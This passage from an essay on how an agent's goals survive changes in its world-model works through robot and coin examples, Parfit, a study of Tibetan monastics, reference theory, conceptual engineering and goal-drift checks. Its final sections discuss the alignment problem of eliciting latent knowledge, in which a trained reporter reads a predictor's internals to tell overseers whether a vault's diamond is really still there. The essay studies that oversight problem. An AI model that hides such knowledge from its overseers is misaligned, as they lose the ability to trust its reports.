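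| something that uses recursive language | No | No | No | Yes |

The species, empathy and language definitions all agree about a healthy adult human, so a programmer who tested them only on her colleagues would think they were interchangeable. The species definition resembles a referent-preserving translation with "organism" as the category, and the empathy definition keeps part of the concept's role. The language definition preserves neither the referent nor the role very well.

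Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, treats personhood as the possession of properties such as rationality, which come in degrees, so the question of when an embryo becomes a person need not have a precise answer. An agent could follow him by giving partial protection to things that are partly persons. It would still need to know which properties count and by how much, which the old concept did not specify.

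Some questions about edge cases are factual, though, rather than matters of choice. Parfit imagines an insect or an alien that wriggles after an injury. Even if we know everything about its behaviour and its nerves, he thinks it is a real question whether the creature is in great pain or feels nothing, and he finds it incredible that these could be two descriptions of the same state of affairs. So someone who protects persons because they can suffer still has to find out whether chimpanzees can suffer, while someone who protects them because they are persons only has to decide whether to count chimpanzees as persons.

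Goals about humanity as a whole have the same ambiguity. Sauchelli notes that many writers on existential risk, including risk from AI, don't specify who "we" are. Some include more than our species. Toby Ord's "humanity" covers new kinds of moral agents that we might give rise to, and Hilary Greaves doesn't think it would be a cause for concern in itself if our descendants evolved into another species. Under a purely biological definition, that change would be extinction. A purely psychological definition might include some AI systems, so humanity could "survive" even if only they were left. Sauchelli challenges these writers to find a definition that includes our descendants but excludes dangerous AI systems.

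### Monks who deny the self

Parfit expected his view to be hard to live by. He thought that accepting it could weaken people's special concern for their own future, but that they might still feel as if it were false. Buddhist philosophers go further and predict that someone who sees through the illusion of a lasting self will lose the fear of death and become more generous.

Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018), in *Death and the Self*, tested this on Tibetan Buddhist monastics from two regions of India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans. They first asked 520 people, 60 of them monastics, how similar they expected to be in a week, a year and five years to the person they were now. Answers ran from 0, completely different, to 100, exactly the same. They also asked whether people have a core self that stays the same throughout life.

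Then they measured fear of death in nearly 1,600 people, including 300 monastics. Four items concerned self-annihilation, for instance whether dying a year from now would be frightening because of "the loss and destruction of the self". Finally, 701 Americans, 240 Hindus and 240 monastics imagined that they had six months to live and a single dose of medicine that would give them six more months. If they didn't take it, the dose would go to a stranger with the same disease. Participants made the choice ten times, with the stranger's gain rising from a month or less to more than five years.

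| Group | Connected to future self (0–100) | Has a core self (1–7) | Fears self-annihilation (1–7) | Always keeps the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | Not tested |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | Not tested |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (nonreligious) | 25.7% (Christian), 31.2% (nonreligious) |

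The monastics denied the self more firmly than anyone else, and every one of them answered zero when asked about five years ahead. Yet they feared the destruction of the self most, and a majority would have kept six months of life for themselves even if a stranger could have had more than five years. Thirty Buddhist scholars, asked to answer as a good Buddhist should, gave a fear score of 2.23. Of the monastics, 95% said that the absence of a lasting self helped reassure them about death.

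Nichols and colleagues checked some other explanations. The monastics believed in an afterlife no less than the other groups did, and the fear scale and the medicine question gave consistent results, which makes a fluke less likely. The study can't rule out that the monastics thought their lives would do more good than a stranger's, or that they were more honest about what they would do.

The study also can't show that the doctrine caused the fear, because the researchers compared groups at one time and monastics differ from lay people in much besides this belief. The other rows of the table also suggest caution, since lay Tibetans and Bhutanese mostly denied a core self and Hindus and Americans mostly affirmed one, but all four groups feared self-annihilation about equally. The monastics' total scores for fear of death were also similar to those of most other groups. However, earlier experiments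 cited by Nichols and colleagues found that beliefs about whether the self persists affect charitable giving and judgements about punishment. In another essay on Buddhist culture and the sense of self, Garfield, Nichols and colleagues describe the effects of a Buddhist upbringing as often significant, but not always as expected.

Their own explanation is that the monastics still have a strong sense of being one person throughout their lives, because remembering the past and imagining the future produce it in everyone. They quote *The Life of Milarepa*, a Tibetan classic that tells a yogi's story in the first person. Its narrator recalls finding his mother's bones and being "so overcome with grief that I could hardly stand it". The doctrine may have removed only the belief in a self that continues after death. If so, the monastics face the loss of the only self they still feel they have, while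 Christians and Hindus expect their souls to live on.

In terms of the two-factor theory, the monastics seem to have changed only part of the concept's role. They changed the inferences they draw when asked about the self, but not the fear the concept prompts or their choices about the medicine. That fits Dai's observation that people keep their everyday model and add heuristics to it. A new account of persons can be sincere, and central to someone's religion, without becoming the model her goals depend on. This counts against the prediction that accepting such an account is enough to change what people want, but not against Parfit's claim about what they have reason to want, because even a very persistent fear can be groundless.

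Tibetan philosophers similarly distinguish a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, which argument can remove, from an innate grasping at the self, which they think only prolonged meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators, so the study does not show whether years of practice would change the fear.

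## Deciding which part takes precedence, and checking the result

In most of the hard cases so far, keeping a concept's role and keeping its referent led to different goals. On the two-factor theory, both are part of the concept's meaning. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about how the two parts are connected, but their arguments give little reason to expect that a better account of meaning would show which part to keep when they conflict.

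### What holds the two parts together

Jerry Fodor and Ernest LePore asked why there couldn't be a sentence that people reason with exactly as they do with "Water is greenish", but that is true if and only if 3 is a prime number. Block replies that nothing in the two-factor theory restricts which roles go with which truth conditions. Anyone who accepts that sentences have both roles and truth conditions can ask the same question, whether or not they think these are two parts of meaning.

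This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help the owner of a robot. If a robot's goal had the conceptual role of "collect coins" but the truth conditions of "3 is a prime number", the goal would be met before anyone switched the robot on, and the robot would still spend its time looking for coins.

Block (1986) does connect the two parts, calling the role primary because it determines what kind of reference a word has. He borrows an example from Kripke in which Moses did none of the things in the Bible and was really an Egyptian fig merchant who spread stories about himself. People who consider this possibility tend to conclude that Moses didn't do those things, rather than that he never existed. Block thinks this reaction comes from how names work in our thinking, so we can discover how they work just by reflecting.

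Suppose a pilgrim who wants to pray at the grave of Moses learns that the fig merchant story is true. On Block's account, the merchant's grave is the grave of Moses. She now knows what her words refer to, but she may no longer want to pray there, because she wanted to honour a lawgiver.

Fodor made a stronger complaint in 1987, which Senor (1992) quotes in *Two-factor theories, meaning holism, and intentionalistic psychology*. On Twin Earth, Oscar₂'s thought about the wet liquid is true because XYZ is wet. But it has the same conceptual role as Oscar₁'s thought, which is true only if water is wet. Two-factor theory therefore seems to imply that Oscar₂'s thought both is and isn't true because of facts about water. Senor answers that Fodor misdescribes the theory. On his reading, the role is only one of two factors that together determine a thought's content, so it doesn't supply a second content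 that could contradict the first.

This reply works for beliefs, but a goal also has to guide action. Even if the role has no truth conditions of its own, it still moves the robot's gripper towards a token.

In *Twin Pleas*, Toribio (1997) objects that two independent factors can't explain how someone's inner states come to be about the world, or why acting on them usually succeeds. In her view, the connection Block draws between the factors only determines which theory of reference is most plausible, and doesn't explain how being able to tell things apart leads a person to the right thing. A robot's designer needs such an explanation, but it would mostly describe how role and referent work together when they agree.

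A further objection concerns mistakes. If role alone determined meaning, every use of a concept would help determine its meaning, including the uses we call mistakes. The robot picks up tokens as well as coins, so its concept would mean *coin or token*, and picking up a token would not be a mistake. Adding the referent seems to solve this by giving a standard that a use can fail to meet. But when the referent is coins and the role fits both coins and tokens, someone has to decide that the referent overrules the role. They could equally decide that the role overrules the referent, in which case the concept covers both and was assigned the wrong referent. Critics of the two-factor theory argue that any reason for putting one part first assumes that it should come first.

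The robot has to pick up the token or leave it, so its owner has to choose between the goal's role and its referent. A two-factor theorist could keep both when describing the robot, because a psychologist can use the role to predict what it will do while an accountant uses the referent to count its mistakes.

### From reference to value

Even if philosophers agreed on a theory of reference, the owner would still need a way to infer what her robot should do from what her words refer to. Bishop and Stich use the term "flight to reference" for arguments of this general kind, in which a philosopher adopts a theory of reference, uses it to show that some word does or doesn't refer to anything, and then draws a conclusion about another subject, such as what exists.

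Their main example is the debate about whether beliefs and desires exist. Some philosophers think that everyday psychology is a badly mistaken theory, and that a theory's terms refer only to things that have most of the properties the theory describes. They conclude that "belief" refers to nothing and that there are no beliefs. William Lycan agrees that everyday psychology might be badly mistaken, but he prefers a causal theory of reference, so he expects "belief" to refer to some inner state that we don't yet understand well, in which case there are beliefs. The two sides can agree about the psychology and still disagree about what exists, just because they hold different theories of reference.

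Both sides rely on the principle that something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it. Bishop and Stich accept this principle, but they object that neither side has shown that its theory of reference satisfies it. They made the same objection to Kitcher's argument about Priestley.

Kitcher suggested to Bishop and Stich that scientists argue in a similar way. Astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that there was another planet, and then worked out where to look for Neptune and how bright it would be. Bishop and Stich reply that the astronomers had extremely well-confirmed theories to support each step, whereas philosophers of reference have nothing comparable. Saying that the principle is all there is to reference doesn't help either. The principle then needs no further defence, but we can find out whether "belief" refers to an inner state only by first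 finding out whether that state is a belief.

An argument about goals would need a different principle, perhaps that someone who wants to promote F should value a thing if and only if "F" refers to it. This principle has the same gap, and it isn't obviously true. The pilgrim could know the correct theory of reference, and know that it picks out the merchant's grave, and still have no reason to go there. So Bishop and Stich's objection also applies to values, and it is stronger there than it was for existence.

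Reference still matters when someone has a separate reason to follow it. For example, an executor should find out what the words in a dead woman's will referred to because he promised her he would carry it out, not because a theory of meaning requires it.

### Five rules

If a theory of meaning can't settle the choice, the owner needs a rule for it. There are at least five:

1. **Role first.** Always choose the role-preserving translation.
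2. **Referent first.** Always choose the referent-preserving translation.
3. **Role fixes referent.** Use the role that the concept had when the agent acquired the goal to find something in its surroundings at that time, and keep aiming at that. This resembles Block's account of how role and surroundings together determine reference.
4. **Reason.** Find out why the agent had the goal, and keep whichever part served that reason.
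5. **Ask.** Let the person whose goal it is decide.

The table applies them to one case from each of the earlier sections. The last column is a guess at what people would answer.

| Case | Role first | Referent first | Role fixes referent | Reason | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins and tokens | Both | Coins | Coins, if the tokens came later | Whatever the owner can spend | Probably coins |
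| Cinnabar pills | A medicine that works | Cinnabar | Cinnabar | A medicine that works | Probably no more cinnabar |
| Water and a lookalike | Both | Water | Water, if the agent has a record | Both, if it was for thirst | Depends on the designer |
| Witches | Nobody | The accused women | Nobody, if magic was essential | Nobody | Probably nobody |
| Mass limit with a fast body | Depends on how the agent measured mass | No answer | No answer | Remove it to protect the floor, or leave it if the aim was to save metal | She picks a mass |
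| Caloric | Electricity or disordered motion | Nothing | Nothing, if it had to be a fluid | Disordered motion | Probably disordered motion |
| Surviving a division | Two transplants | One transplant | One transplant | No answer, if survival has no further reason | People disagree |

Putting the role first gives the wrong result for the tokens and two answers for caloric. Putting the referent first is much worse for the cinnabar taker and the accused women. Letting the role fix the referent avoids some of these mistakes, but only if the owner already knows which beliefs were essential to the role, as in the witch case. Whether it works also depends on what the concept includes. A person's concept of water includes the idea that a lookalike isn't water, while a robot's concept of a coin might include only camera images.

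The reason rule does best, though partly because the cases came with reasons attached. It gives no answer about survival, because many people want survival for its own sake. This limits its success in other cases too. The man who took cinnabar wanted to live longer, so following his reason leads from the pills to survival, which is also what the woman facing surgery wants. Reasons eventually end in something wanted for its own sake, and at that point we still have to choose between role and referent.

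Asking lets people consider things nobody wrote down. But someone translating her own goal can only ask herself, and she would then have to use one of the other rules. The person asked may also object to a good answer. Yudkowsky considers a case in which a superintelligent machine works out what people would want if they knew more, and one person can reject the result. He worries that an ancient Greek might have recoiled from a future that cared little for a glorious death in battle.

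It is reasonable to look first for the reason behind the goal. If there is none, the owner should consider whether the agent cared about a particular thing, such as a grandfather's coin, and keep the referent if it did. Whenever the person can still answer, the owner should show her what would happen under each rule, keeping the conceptual role or keeping the referent, before choosing.

### Keeping the subject by keeping the function

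The reason rule resembles an idea from *conceptual engineering*, in which philosophers try to improve concepts rather than only analyse them. Peter Strawson's work is the source of an objection to this, that changing a concept's meaning changes the subject. Similarly, a translated goal could turn out to be a different goal with the same name.

Sally Haslanger, who proposed a new meaning for "woman", thinks that a concept can survive a change of meaning if it keeps its function. Michael Prinzing agrees, because he thinks that concepts are tools and that a tool's function makes it the tool it is. On this view, a translated goal is still about the same subject if the new concept has the same function as the old one.

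But a concept can have several functions. Prinzing's list for marriage includes keeping track of a legal status, upholding a religious sacrament and keeping track of a special romantic relationship. Suppose a woman set up a trust in 1900 to give money to newly married couples, and its trustees now have to decide whether same-sex couples qualify. If she wanted to help couples furnish a home, the trustees should pay, but not if she wanted to support the sacrament as her church understood it. If she wanted both, the trustees can't settle the matter by appealing to the concept's function. Prinzing thinks that when the functions of a concept conflict, people have to replace it with separate concepts or give it up, so the trustees would still have to choose.

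Critics also argue that Haslanger's own improvements change a concept's function and therefore, by her own standard, replace the concept. Huang (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering, Folk Commitments, and Reflective Equilibrium*, criticises the appeal to a concept's proper function, which he treats as a prevailing answer to Strawson's objection, and points out that function is a theoretical notion. The founder of the trust may never have thought about what the concept of marriage was for, but she probably knew why she was giving away her money. Trustees therefore usually have better evidence about the reason for a goal than about the function of the concepts used to state it.

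Herman Cappelen thinks topics are coarser than meanings, a view that doesn't rely on functions. Two people can therefore talk about the same topic, and even say the same thing, when their words differ slightly in meaning. One objection is that our judgements about when this happens are unstable. The United Nations defines torture as inflicting severe suffering to get information or to punish. The US Department of Justice used a definition that required pain as intense as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent impairment of a significant body function. If a prisoner suffered organ failure, both institutions would report that he was tortured, and they would seem to agree. If he suffered terribly but recovered fully, their reports would contradict each other. An agent that tried to prevent torture would protect far fewer people under the Justice Department's definition, even if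 the topic was the same.

*What Topic Continuity Problem?* (2022) argues that a topic can survive when a new concept replaces the old one, depending on what the topic was and whether someone has replaced a conceptual *tool* or a conceptual *role*. For example, someone who replaces the concept of caloric with that of disordered motion has changed the tool but kept the role of tracking warmth. Mamin (2025), in *Sameness of Subject Matter in Conceptual Amelioration*, starts from the view that changing a concept means replacing it, and also examines how the subject matter can stay the same.

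Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye hold that a concept's identity depends only on its origin. They give the example of *meat*, which covered anything edible in the 12th century and now covers animal flesh, but on their view is still the same concept. Suppose a monastic order vowed in the 12th century to go without meat on Fridays. A monk today could have the same concept as the founders and still not know whether the vow allows him to eat onions, so keeping the concept is not enough to keep the goal.

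### Checking a translated goal

An owner can test a translation before she lets the agent act on it.

The owner can start by comparing the old and new goals on familiar cases. New theories in astronomy still have to explain why the Sun appears to rise and set, and Yudkowsky thinks a translated goal should similarly preserve most ordinary judgements. A disagreement doesn't prove the translation is wrong, since the new model may have exposed a false belief, as it did with cinnabar, but the owner should be able to name that belief. She should also test lookalikes, because testing only coins won't reveal that the new goal covers tokens.

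Another check is to translate the goal into the new model and back. In de Blanc's corridor, a goal of standing at the third place kept about 86% of its value there after one round trip. A large loss means the translation has blurred distinctions the old goal relied on. But a consistent mistake can pass this check. If a map turned coins into buttons on the way out and buttons into coins on the way back, the old goal would return intact. The round trip should also start from the old model, because one that starts from the new model can lose far more, as it did in the corridor.

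The owner can also compare a direct translation with one that goes through every model in between. Suppose an agent wants to stand beside a chair 20 metres along a 30-metre corridor. Its first model divides the corridor into four places, at 0, 10, 20 and 30 metres, so its goal is the third place. Later models have five evenly spaced places, then six, and so on. At each change, the agent moves its goal to the nearest new place and forgets the old one.

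The five-place model has places at 0, 7.5, 15, 22.5 and 30 metres, so the goal moves from 20 metres to 22.5. The six-place model has places every 6 metres, and the nearest to 22.5 is 24. But an agent that went directly from four places to six would choose 18 metres, the nearest to 20.

| Places in the model | Goal after stepwise translation | Goal after direct translation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 m | 20 m |
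| 5 | 22.5 m | 22.5 m |
| 6 | 24 m | 18 m |
| 10 | 26.7 m | 20 m |
| 100 | 29.7 m | 20 m |

The stepwise goal always ends one place from the right-hand end. No single step moves it more than 2.5 metres, and every step would pass the round-trip check, because translating the goal back to the previous model returns it to where it was. But with 100 places, the agent stands almost 10 metres from its chair, although its model is accurate enough to put the agent exactly at the chair.

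Roderick Chisholm described a similar problem about identity. Adam lived to 930 and Noah to 950. It seems that Adam could have lived one year longer and still been Adam, and that Noah could have lived one year less and still been Noah. After 20 such steps they have exchanged ages, and if we exchange their other properties in the same way, Adam ends up just like Noah. David Lewis concluded that anyone who allows small changes in identity also has to allow large ones. His idea that a thing can fill a role "near enough" has the same weakness if an agent applies it repeatedly to the latest version of its goal.

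One remedy is to keep the original goal and its samples and translate from them each time, though this isn't always better than translating step by step. If the agent discovered while using its five-place model that it had misread its tape measure, and that the chair was really at 23 metres, a direct translation would bring back the old mistake. When the two routes disagree, the owner should find the step where they diverge and check whether the agent learned something there or just rounded.

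Yudkowsky also suggests asking what someone would have valued if she had always known the facts and nobody had told her to be upset about them. A person who grew up knowing that heat is disordered motion would probably like warm rooms as much as anyone. A magistrate who had always known there is no magic would never have wanted to punish witches.

Asking what someone would have wanted if they had always known the truth helps separate a goal from the shock of a discovery, but it can mislead about particular attachments. Suppose a mother learns that the hospital mixed up two newborns ten years ago. If she had always known, she would have raised the other child, but that is no reason to stop loving the one she raised. The question works better for a goal that depended on a general belief than for one that grew out of a shared history.

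### Whether clear cases can settle unclear ones

Each check compares a translation with something the owner can already judge, so unfamiliar cases are harder to test. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have argued that no automatic method can reliably extend a concept to such cases from clear examples alone. They start from the Alignment Research Center's problem of eliciting latent knowledge. An AI system predicts what a camera in a vault will show if somebody carries out a plan. The system's owner wants to know whether the vault's diamond will still be there. She can judge this for simple plans, such as those that move only one part of the vault's machinery. For complicated plans, she hopes to train a *reporter*, which reads the system's internal calculations and answers yes or no.

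The researchers require two things of any automatic method for finding a reporter:

- **Safety.** If its training examples contain no errors, the reporter never answers yes when the true answer is no. It may wrongly answer no.
- **Generalisation.** The reporter answers yes in at least one case that the owner couldn't judge herself.

They also assume that the predictor's calculations contain the information that the reporter needs.

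Suppose the owner can judge 1,000 cases, and the reporter answers yes in one more. This yes must be correct, so there are now 1,001 cases with reliable answers. The owner can use them as a new set of clear cases and run the method again. If she can always find a suitable predictor for the larger set, she can repeat this until the original 1,000 cases have settled all the others.

The researchers find this hard to believe, because people often use their values when they extend a concept. At a paragliding event one of them attended, only licensed pilots counted as qualified. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could have extended their categories in several sensible ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes.

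They give a sharper example in reply to a reader. A robot surgeon could turn a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would seem healthy, but it couldn't digest any food on Earth and would starve. The owner may never have heard that molecules can be left- or right-handed, so her training examples for the reporter wouldn't cover this. Moving or rotating the dog is harmless, and so is mirroring a diamond. The researchers think a reporter could tell which changes matter only if it knew what people value about dogs and diamonds. It needs this knowledge both to extend a concept indefinitely and to know when to stop. But the training examples covered only plain factual questions, so it is unclear where the knowledge would come from.

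The researchers don't claim to have proved that such a method is impossible. They found no contradiction, and they haven't shown that the repeated process would reach every case. The process also depends heavily on the safety requirement. They suspect that a considerably weaker one would be enough, but errors could then build up as they did in the corridor. If each round had an independent 1% chance of adding a wrong yes, the chance of no errors in 100 rounds would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

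One reader objected that the set of cases changes during the argument. At the start, the question must have an objective answer in every case, which excludes situations where nobody could say what "the diamond" or "the vault" means. Later, the researchers are surprised that the method would have to answer questions that depend on human values. Including such questions makes the assumption that someone can always find a suitable predictor much stronger, so it isn't surprising that strange results follow. The objection seems right, and it weakens the case for a general impossibility. But an owner who is translating a goal can't exclude the unclear cases in advance, because the agent may create them.

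Another reader thought that the reporter could sometimes answer "ambiguous", so that an agent could choose plans that lead to clear cases. For example, to make sure that nobody is burning in a volcano, the agent can aim for a world where this is obviously true, even if it can't classify every arrangement of molecules as a person or not. A third reader thought that some extensions are plainly safe, such as the logical consequences of the training examples, so the process could stop at a limited set without knowing much about values. The researchers would still want to know how the process recognises the edge of that set, because a mirrored dog would look to its owner like a clear member of it.

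Steering towards clear cases does little harm for a goal like the mass limit, but it can be harmful for other goals. For the woman facing surgery, a single transplant is a much clearer case of survival than two. An agent following this policy for her would ask the surgeon to destroy half of her brain, which would make it less likely that anyone wakes up with her memories.
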